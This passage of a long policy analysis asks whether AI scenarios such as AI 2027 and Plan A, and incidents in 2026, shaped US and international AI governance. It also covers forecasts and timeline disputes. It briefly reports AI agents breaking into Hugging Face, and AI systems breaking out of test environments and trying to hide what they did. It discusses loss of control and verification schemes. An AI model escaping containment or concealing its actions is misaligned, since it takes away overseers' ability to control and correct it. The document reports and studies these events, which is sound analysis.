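Coxon's case, by contrast, suggests that warnings can change a politician's position, at least when they come from people who build the technology and recent events make them believable. Kokotajlo left OpenAI over similar fears in 2024, but his departure seems to have drawn far less reaction in Congress. When Coxon said much the same thing two years later, after the summer's incidents, lawmakers in both parties demanded action. A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, phoned Thune and then published his own call to slow down. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

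### The case for capability and elections

Scenarios and incidents may both have had little effect on policy. More capable models worry officials directly, as Mythos did. They are also more likely to cause serious incidents, frighten the people who work on them and make an old scenario look accurate. Official concern would therefore rise along with incidents, developers' fears and the scenario's apparent accuracy, even if neither the incidents nor the scenario influenced policy.

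Several people close to the debate have cited growing capabilities as the reason. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, said in February, before Mythos and the summer's incidents, that political opinion had moved his way "mostly because the capabilities are increasing". In September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, justified the company's request for federal rules by citing "a new chapter in AI capabilities". He added, in terms close to Kingdon's, that "the AI policy window is open, for now". Lehane had a clear incentive to talk about his company's powerful models rather than its break-in.

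Politicians rarely say that they are acting because of an election, so their silence is weak evidence against an electoral motive. They had an electoral reason to act on AI. The Straits Times cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Local opposition to data centres was also a problem for Republicans before the vote on 3 November. Kupor said the administration had an obligation to take people's "anxieties and the concerns" seriously.

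However, only about 1% of Americans named technology as the country's biggest problem that month, and a politician who mainly wanted votes would have done better to talk about prices. Politics may explain why the response was voluntary better than it explains the timing. A voluntary accord let Trump appear to act without upsetting an industry whose executives and investors were among the largest donors to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports him.

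The White House announced the deadlines for auditors a month after the midterms of 3 November. This is weak evidence against the purely electoral explanation, since an administration concerned only with getting through the midterms would have had no reason to continue after them. The evidence is weak because the deadlines required very little of the administration and dropping the subject would have been embarrassing.

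The best test of capability's effect on policy would separate what models can do from what they have done. Mythos was nearly a case of capability without an incident, and an executive order followed within about two months. The visa applications were an incident that required little capability, and a reporting rule followed on the day that Anthropic disclosed its incidents to the task force. Capability and incidents can apparently each produce a policy response alone, which is a reason to doubt any account that relies on only one.

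### Why the sequence cannot settle it

A measure announced soon after an alarming event was not necessarily a response to it, because by September something alarming was nearly always in the news. If an incident, a resignation or a warning from the head of a company made headlines every ten days, a measure announced on a random date would follow the latest one by only five days on average, even if none of them had influenced it.

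The order of public events can also mislead because work on a measure starts long before its announcement. Thune and Klobuchar had introduced a version of their bill in earlier years. Sanders and Casar's plan for a ban was in the news by 3 September, before Coxon resigned. The events of that month affected how seriously people took the two proposals but not what they contained.

Anyone who looks for a policy's causes only in the month before it will find incidents but miss the influence of scenarios. An incident produces a reaction within days or not at all, while a scenario might change what a young congressional aide believes a year before that aide drafts anything.

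Even exact dates would not be enough to separate the scenario's influence from the incident's. That would require comparing governments that had neither, only a scenario, only an incident, and both. The United States had neither before April 2025, only the scenario for about a year after that, and both from July 2026. No American government has faced a break-in like the one at Hugging Face without years of warnings about AI escaping control already in circulation, so nobody can say whether officials would have reacted the same way without those warnings. If an incident leads to rules only where warnings have prepared people for it, then both were necessary, and the question of which did more has no answer.

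Some of this can still be investigated by comparing versions of the Senate bill from before and after the summer of 2026 to see what its sponsors added. New duties to contain models during tests would suggest that the incidents influenced the bill, while new limits on using AI to do AI research would suggest that the scenarios did, since the agents at Hugging Face gave nobody a reason to think of such limits. Changes that had already appeared in drafts from early 2026 would suggest that neither was the cause and that senators had been watching the models improve.

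## Effects on international AI agreements

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system a company or country may build. The first legally binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments have so far addressed the dangers of advanced AI through summits, voluntary declarations and proposals. A few came soon after a public warning, which may or may not have caused them.

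### From the open letters to Paris

The best candidate for an international agreement influenced by public warnings about AI risk is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Eight days later, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. He quoted the statement in a speech that October, but added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union signed the declaration, which recognized that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. The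 United States and China both signed, but the declaration was not legally binding.

No AI system had caused a serious incident that spring, so the Bletchley summit is some evidence that warnings alone can lead governments to meet. But Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement came out, and G7 leaders had discussed AI at their summit just before that meeting. The statement probably strengthened an interest he already had. It also described no scenario, and all three executives had signed it.

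Governments' earlier interest in AI safety had largely faded before *AI 2027* was published. When the series of summits reached Paris in February 2025, the French hosts called theirs the AI Action Summit, and Vice President Vance told the delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. About 60 countries signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

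### What governments have done since AI 2027

| Step | Date | Parties | Does it bind? | What came before it | Link to a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | European Commission and the companies that sign | Voluntary, but signing helps companies comply with the binding AI Act | AI Act of 2024, first draft of the code in November 2024 | None known |
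| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Created August 2025, first full dialogue July 2026 | UN member states | No | UN advisory body of 2023, Global Digital Compact of 2024 | None known |
| New Delhi summit | February 2026 | Governments, companies and the UN | No | Summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris | None known |
| Technology executives' appeal to the UN Security Council | 23 September 2026 | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face | No | Summer's incidents, Coxon's resignation, executives' calls to slow down | A minister's comparison with a 1968 film |
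| AI incident warning system | Reported 3 October 2026 | United States, with China if it accepts | Proposal only | Summer's incidents, American and Chinese talks in September | None known |
| Manchester Compact | Set out 30 November 2026 | Britain, for the G20 | Proposal only | Letter from the AI Security Institute, calls with company heads, a cyberattack | None known, but its main danger is also that of *AI 2027* |

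The steps taken in 2025 and early 2026 came from processes that officials had started before *AI 2027* was published. The steps taken in autumn 2026 followed real incidents and warnings from AI company leaders. Only the EU's code is attached to binding law, which the EU had passed in 2024.

The code requires its signatories to assess whether people could lose control of their most capable models. It was published three months after the scenario, but its first draft had already listed loss of control as a risk in November 2024, along with the use of AI to automate AI research, so the scenario did not introduce either risk to the code.

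The UN's work is older still. Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'* traces it from a 2017 speech by Secretary-General António Guterres through an advisory body in 2023 to the Global Digital Compact, which gave the UN its mandate in 2024. Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025) describes the September 2025 meetings that began the effort to consider curbs on AI. According to Johnson, the scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI could do catastrophic damage, either by itself or through human misuse. A month later, when the first full dialogue was held in Geneva, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio told delegates that continued growth in AI's intelligence "sounds like science fiction, but it's a real possibility".

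Most of that dialogue was about other issues. Guterres wanted child safety tests, renewable power for data centres and help for countries that can't afford AI. In New Delhi he had asked for $3 billion to spread the technology. According to UN India, he said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. For many UN members, the most pressing problem with advanced AI is lack of access to it, and they have little role in a scenario about two superpowers racing to superintelligence.

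Campaigners have tried to narrow the agenda to a few prohibitions. In September 2025, scientists and former leaders urged governments to agree on "red lines" that AI must never cross and to have them in place by the end of 2026 (The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025)). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the appeal (The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN*). The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, repeated the demand on 7 September 2026 and spoke of an existential risk to humanity (The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026)). Governments have not agreed on any red lines, with less than a month left before the campaigners' deadline.

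### The appeals of autumn 2026

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, two of the executives who had not signed in 2025, made their own appeal to the UN Security Council at a meeting France convened. Altman told the council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

Their requests were more modest than their language. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to check what the most advanced models can do. Altman wanted common standards, fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing threats. Both said their companies would slow down if necessary, but ABC News' *OpenAI,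 Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models in the week since their CEOs first called for a slower pace.

Security Council resolutions can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them, and neither wanted one on AI. The day before the council met, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "rejects" global regulation of AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at the meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global bodies. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques and promoted open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

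Only one official clearly drew on a story. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and to the dawn of the atomic age. Like Krishnamoorthi with *The Matrix*, he chose a film his audience already knew.

The United States objected to global AI rules but still held talks with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed rogue AI agents with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September, and the United States planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents (Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). The system would resemble a Cold War hotline and would not restrict what either country builds. Trump had said a week earlier that he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

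Britain has the most ambitious official plan. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that the prime minister first promised to seek a global agreement on 22 September, the day before the Security Council met. He gave the details to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The Manchester Compact would have four parts, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

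- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. OpenBrain's systems do this in *AI 2027*, but he gave other sources for the warning. He had talked to the government's AI Security Institute and, two days earlier, to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In a letter dated 29 November, the institute's directors told him that no known method makes an AI model consistently act as its developers intend. According to the letter, quoted in Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026), OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice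 what it paid its human researchers, not counting shares. Burnham also cited a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he believed AI had assisted, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The compact would probably be voluntary, because the G20 works by consensus and can't make law. It may delay binding rules in Britain, where the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a domestic AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight now (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). If the United States blocks the compact, Britain could end up with neither an international agreement nor a domestic law.

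### Plan A

Of the well-known scenarios, *AI 2040: Plan A* is the most direct attempt to produce an agreement. The AI Futures Project published it on 9 July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction, although the group does claim to predict what would happen if governments followed it. The group thinks most AI policies fail a test it calls scenario scrutiny, which is trying to write a detailed and plausible story in which the policy succeeds. It wrote *Plan A* as a scenario mainly to put its own proposal through this test, whereas *AI 2027* was a warning.

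The story begins much like *AI 2027*, with American companies on course to build superintelligence in 2030. A series of shocks like the announcement of Mythos convinces the president that events are out of control. Advisers warn that if America slowed down alone, China would overtake it, so in 2029 the two governments agree to slow down together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the story's text, the authors let themselves assume a wise American government, but every other country had to behave as it plausibly would, including by trying to cheat. They think China would agree because it has similar fears and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

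The agreement has four principles, which Kokotajlo sets out in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

To buy time, the two countries prohibit the rapid acceleration that occurs when AI systems take over AI research. Progress continues at a more normal speed, then pauses in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems work on making superintelligence safe, and the pause can last until that problem is solved.

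Under public research, companies publish what happens in the data centres where they train their most advanced models, including the designs and training methods, so outsiders could spot a dangerous experiment or a hidden bias. Conversations with customers are supposed to stay private.

AI spreads widely because the research is public and nobody can race ahead. Dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so no company or president ends up in sole control of the most capable systems.

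Chips would pile up during a long slowdown agreed between America and China. If the deal then collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. Under one proposal, called mutually assured compute destruction after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, each side must therefore be able to destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal. The data centres could have kill switches or stand in third countries, where a strike would be less likely to start a world war. America might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada.

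The agreement depends on verification. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Alexander thinks this is possible because only a few companies design or make such chips, and most of the chips are in enormous buildings that are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the existing chips. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet and would take a year or two to develop. Kokotajlo expects the first hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

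The missing 1.5% of chips is one reason the slowdown can't last forever. According to the paper's calculations, a country that trained AI in secret on its hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander adds that arms control agreements tend to break down. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026.

Life would still change faster during this slowdown than ever before. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs, and everyone would live on a dividend from an economy that can double in a year. Readers who doubt that AI can produce such growth will probably doubt the rest of the scenario.

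*Plan A* puts the chance that governments adopt something like its proposal at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks the plan would still end in total catastrophe about 15% of the time. On these figures, the chance that governments adopt it and avoid total catastrophe is about 4–17%.

### Responses to Plan A

No government appears to have taken a public position on Plan A. Kokotajlo expected this, and told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it was still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that was "probably not going to listen". By late July he had changed his mind about the order of events. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since Chinese developers largely build on American progress and would slow down too. He did not mention a deal with China in his September speech to the Senate.

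Semafor wrote that the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed. *total research transparency would be nice* called it the most comprehensive vision of how things could go well if superintelligence is close and hard to control. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that the story's frightened presidential candidates look for dramatic answers to AI, but none proposes that the government take over the AI companies, which might be easier than a treaty with China.

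The most detailed criticism is an online essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which objects that the plan describes how each country could cripple the other's economy but not how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. In one episode of the plan, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban this and Chinese regulators don't, so the US president phones Xi Jinping and they threaten each other until Xi gives in. The essay's author thinks that neither government would accept such a risk without agreed procedures for settling disputes, and that any procedure acceptable to one would probably be unacceptable to the other.

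A dangerous AI project is harder to identify than missiles in the air, which radar can detect. No instrument can show that a project has become dangerous, and experts would disagree about whether it had. Each government would have to worry that its rival might destroy its data centres because of a misjudgement or an unrelated dispute. China might also decide that it depends less on AI chips than its rival does, and would gain if both sides lost them.

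One co-author of the scenario replied that they would welcome a better decision-making system, and that even muddling through with open research would be safer than the current race. This is a fair defence of the plan as an improvement, but it does less to show that anyone would sign it.

The essay also casts doubt on whether China would want the deal. American models are perhaps eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, electricity, robots and much else, and its leaders may not believe they are losing. The reply was that if China catches up, the United States will have more reason to want a deal. This is true, but a deal needs both sides to agree, and at any given time one of them may think it is winning.

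Another objection is that the monitoring equipment would give governments physical access to nearly everything people do with AI. The plan reserves some computing power for consumers with a guarantee that nobody stores their data, but caps it at 100,000 top-end chips, compared with 100 billion without that guarantee. The author who replied was willing to raise the private share and drop the plan's ban on new advanced open models. The concession on open models matters for diplomacy because China's ambassador was promoting them at the UN.

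### Plan A beside the official proposals

| Plan A | Closest official or company proposal |
|---|---|
| No superintelligence until 2040, and limits on automated AI research | Burnham's principle that humans must keep control, with no limit or date |
| All research at the frontier made public | Manchester Compact: developers open about risks and quick to report incidents |
| American and Chinese auditors in each other's data centres | Manchester Compact: independent experts check developers. Amodei: ways for states to check what models can do |
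| Each side able to destroy the other's new data centres | None |
| A deal between the United States and China, later extended to others | American proposal to warn China about serious incidents |

Governments are discussing how to learn about dangers, while Plan A would restrict what anyone may build. The parts of Plan A that overlap with those discussions are also its least original. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a June brief by UN science advisers, had already named computing power as one of the most promising things to inspect. That same month, Beall (2025) told Congress in written testimony that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived" and that a treaty might be necessary. In November, eight months before Plan A, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) set out a full draft treaty. It accepts that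 inspections could leak secrets and that the agreement would hurt industry, but argues that racing is more dangerous.

No government's proposal so far includes Plan A's most unusual ideas, fully public research and data centres that a rival can destroy, but five months is a short time for a government to adopt anything. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

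### How much credit scenarios deserve

If scenarios have influenced diplomacy, the most likely route is probably through the AI companies. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have played the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises. On 28 July 2026, less than three weeks after Plan A came out, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Amodei then took his warning to the Security Council, and in November Burnham consulted him, among others, before calling for an agreement.

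On this account, the scenarios helped AI researchers picture how they might lose control of AI, the researchers persuaded their employers, and the employers alarmed governments. Ministers could then be acting on ideas from *AI 2027* without having read it. The change in official language fits this account. The Bletchley declaration mentioned problems of control but not self-improving AI, which is now central to the British prime minister's case.

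But each link has another explanation. Amodei was publishing research on AI accidents in 2016, long before *AI 2027*, and many of the signatories presumably joined their companies with similar worries. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in the same month as the statement. AI companies had also begun to automate their own research by then, as *AI 2027* predicted, so an official could learn about the danger from OpenAI's accounts rather than from the scenario.

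The evidence against any large effect is more direct. Officials have explained their proposals in some detail, citing incidents, scientific advice and conversations with executives. The United States, whose vice president read *AI 2027*, has done the most to resist global rules. Britain is leading the effort to write them, though no British minister is known to have mentioned the scenario. The vice president alone does not decide US policy, but if scenarios made governments more willing to reach agreements, the effect should be easiest to see in the United States.

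The lack of a plan does not seem to have held Washington back either. When Bessent complained in October about "alarmism without solutions" from people in the AI industry, Plan A had been online for almost three months, with separate supplements on verification, transparency and security. He himself proposed a system for telling China when something had gone wrong.

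## The costs of sensational framing

Other critics go further than Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose complaint about alarmism Stan reported in October 2026. They say that dramatic AI scenarios look more precise than they are, lose credibility when their dates slip, encourage governments to race, frighten investors and present advocacy as forecasting. If these effects are large, scenarios could do more harm than good even if they persuade some officials. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little support for another common criticism, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

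### Detail and false precision

Adding detail to a story tends to make it more convincing, but can only make it less likely to come true in full. Suppose a scenario has eight steps, each with an 85% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Each step seems likely, but the chance of all eight happening is 0.85⁸, or about 27%.

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a single event within it. In a 1983 article, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported asking one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would break off relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, although the second outcome can't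 happen without the first. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine. *AI 2027* gives reasons for almost every event it describes, which may make its scenario seem more likely in the same way.

Eli Lifland, one of its co-authors, said in the AXRP podcast interview *50* (2026) that the team wrote what it thought most likely on the big questions, such as misalignment and government involvement, and then had to fill in details it knew were improbable. He recalled giving only about a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the story's AI systems end up with.

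Most of these details could be wrong without changing the ending. If a catastrophe depends on only three of the eight steps, their combined chance is 61%, and other stories might reach the same ending. The 27% is therefore the chance of one story, not the chance of disaster, and a critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in *AI 2027* and calls the result the risk from AI is also mistaken. But a reader can't easily tell which steps the ending depends on, because the story presents them all as equally certain.

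The title of AI 2027 has caused more trouble than any of its details, because 2027 was the most likely year for AGI in its authors' forecasts and not the median. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave part of the reason for the gap soon after publication. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each had a 30% chance of happening, and any of them would delay AI, none would be likely enough to go into the story. But if they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A story that picks the most likely event at each step therefore leaves out every such delay, even though at least one will probably happen, and tends to run too fast.

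This means there is no contradiction, but it is also a good argument against putting the most likely year in the title, because many more people have heard the title than have read a note about modes and medians.

### The argument over the timeline model

Several research supplements accompanied the story, including a model of when AI would take over coding from a leading company's engineers. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, much of it about time horizons. An AI system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR, the evaluation group, had found that time horizons were doubling at a fairly steady rate. The model gave much of its weight to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

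On the modellers' central estimates, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. These shrinking intervals have a finite sum:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months, the curve predicts an AI system that can do tasks of infinite length. The model started from AI that could do 15-minute tasks, but the curve would reach infinity in the same month if it started from nanosecond tasks. The modellers chose the 10% by judgement and attached no uncertainty to it, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. Titotal also showed that a graph the team had shared on social media did not match a typical run of the model.

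Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that titotal had found real mistakes, and they paid a $500 reward for them. They withdrew one of their arguments for the faster curve and agreed to correct the graph. But they defended the curve as plausible over the next few years, because moving from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. They also said they had relied more on a second method, which this problem affected much less. Their revised model had medians of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coding and still gave a 25–40% chance of it arriving by the end of 2027. They called their approach the "least bad" one available and challenged critics to build something better.

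Titotal was right that the model was fragile, and its replacement had a similar weakness. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the replacement has 33 parameters, compared with eight in its own model, and that changing just one of the 33 could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The forecast date could still have been right, but the calculations added less support for it than their length suggested, and anyone who trusted it was mostly trusting the judgement of the people who chose the parameters. Lifland accepted during the exchange that so many adjustable parameters were a reason to distrust the forecasts.

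### How accurate AI 2027 has been

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
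| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading American company's margin over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The group could have given itself a higher score by averaging the 15 individual predictions, which had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of them concerned computing power, which it did not want to dominate the result. Other forecasters were also too optimistic about the bug-fixing test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for that year. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected the best score on the test to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

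Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts moved later in 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The table shows the date by which each thought there was an even chance that AGI would have arrived. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April figures are calculated from the shift of about a year and a half reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

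| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The AI Futures Project made the April change because new models were better at long coding tasks than it had expected and companies were buying coding agents much faster. In August 2026, it moved its forecasts slightly earlier again and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. It also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI progresses as fast as technically feasible. This removes a difficulty with the original scenario, which would have turned out wrong if it had persuaded governments to slow down.

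The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than six weeks earlier, Kokotajlo had told the Senate there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028.

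New evidence from METR had changed their minds. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), gaining about 29 points a year instead of 15. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI's help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

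This forecast has better evidence behind it than the original, because METR measured an acceleration that the 2025 model had to assume. But the evidence comes from one company, and METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests are. The 80% is explicitly a guess. METR thinks that faster growth in computing power can't explain the acceleration, but 凤凰网 notes that the public version of its report leaves out the specific evidence for this. Lifland and colleagues also warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the conclusion. They still put "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" in the post's title, so the part that most people will see again omits the main condition, that nobody deliberately slows down.

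By December 2026, *AI 2027* looks considerably more accurate about technology than about politics. It labeled early 2026 "Coding Automation", and by September AI was writing almost all the code at the leading companies, as Kokotajlo told the Senate. AI systems have also broken out of test environments and tried to hide what they were doing. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the American ones, close to the six months in the scenario.

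The group judged the story's section for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", less accurate because the Chinese government does not seem to have merged the country's AI projects or made computing power an overriding priority. It also thinks the leading American companies are less secure than OpenBrain was supposed to be by now. The story's worst error was about public attention. Answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the United States had not changed as predicted, although the group wonders whether it chose a poor measure.

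The predictions that made the scenario famous are not due yet, so it is too early to call it right or wrong. In the story, coding becomes fully automated in March 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. Many people wrote the scenario off in January 2026, when its authors' median forecasts were at their latest, but events have since reversed most of that slippage.

### Whether a slipping date has cost credibility

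The January revision produced headlines about a delay. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the "doomer scenario" had moved to 2030. The AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had made substantial errors, such as implying that the authors had once been confident about 2027. Several articles also compared the old most likely year with the new median, which made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. But his median has generally moved earlier since 2018, when it was 2070. It was 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022.

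At least one senior official has cited slow AI progress as evidence against people who warn about AI. In August 2025, after many users found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on social media that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" because no company's model had improved itself and left the others behind. But Sacks had opposed AI regulation well before then, so slow progress gave him an argument for a view he already held.

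Some evidence points the other way. A Senate subcommittee heard Kokotajlo eight months after the headlines about a delay, and other lawmakers have adopted many of his concerns. If officials had stopped taking him seriously in January, the summer's incidents apparently restored his reputation. Nobody has published a survey of how far officials trust *AI 2027*, and the subcommittee's invitation can't show how many officials privately dismiss it.

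Sensational framing could plausibly damage credibility, but no one has measured the effect. The real test will come in 2028 if nothing like superintelligence has appeared. Before then, researchers could show the scenario to congressional staff and give only some of them the history of its revisions. Staff who saw the history might trust the authors less because they changed the date, or more because they disclosed the change.

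A forecaster who is right about the timing of AI might not gain lasting influence, and still has to persuade people about what to do. A reader commenting on an AI Futures Project post compared Kokotajlo with Peter Schiff, a broker who warned of the American housing bubble on television from 2006. By the reader's account, networks booked Schiff constantly after the crash, then lost interest once people rejected his other views, such as returning to gold.

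### When a warning becomes a reason to race

*AI 2027* makes four main claims about superintelligence: that it could arrive soon, that it would give whoever controls it enormous power, that China is close behind, and that its makers may not be able to control it. Only the last is a reason to slow down, and an official who accepts the first three but doubts the fourth has a strong reason to go faster. Vance, who had read at least some of the scenario, worried about what China would do if only the United States paused.

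Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) draws the conclusion that *AI 2027* warns against. Aschenbrenner had worked on the control of superhuman AI at OpenAI until the company dismissed him that spring. In 165 pages, he argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that AI companies were protecting their secrets so badly that China could easily steal them. He expected the American government to take charge through a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. He took the danger of losing control of AI seriously, but thought a comfortable American lead was the best protection against it, because the leader could then spend some months on safety.

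Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The evidence that the essay led to this recommendation is circumstantial. The essay came first, made the same historical comparison, and was well known by then. Ivanka Trump had publicly recommended it that September.

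All of this would probably also be true if the commission had reached the idea on its own. It was reporting on competition with China, which is its job, long before anyone in Congress talked about AGI. The comparison with the Manhattan Project was also common, and it could support the opposite priority. In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond used it in *Politico* to call for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. A citation of the essay would be weak evidence of influence, for the same reasons that lawmakers' citations of *AI 2027* are. An early draft or a commissioner's account of where the idea came from would be much stronger evidence, but neither appears to be public. The essay may well have made the recommendation easier to write, but it hasn't been shown to have caused it.

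The recommendation has not led to a law either. Some members of Congress adopted its language, as Ritchie Torres did at the June 2025 hearing, but Congress has not set up a crash programme to build AGI. The race framing in the White House's AI Action Plan has had more practical effect, but officials had many reasons for it that did not come from any scenario.

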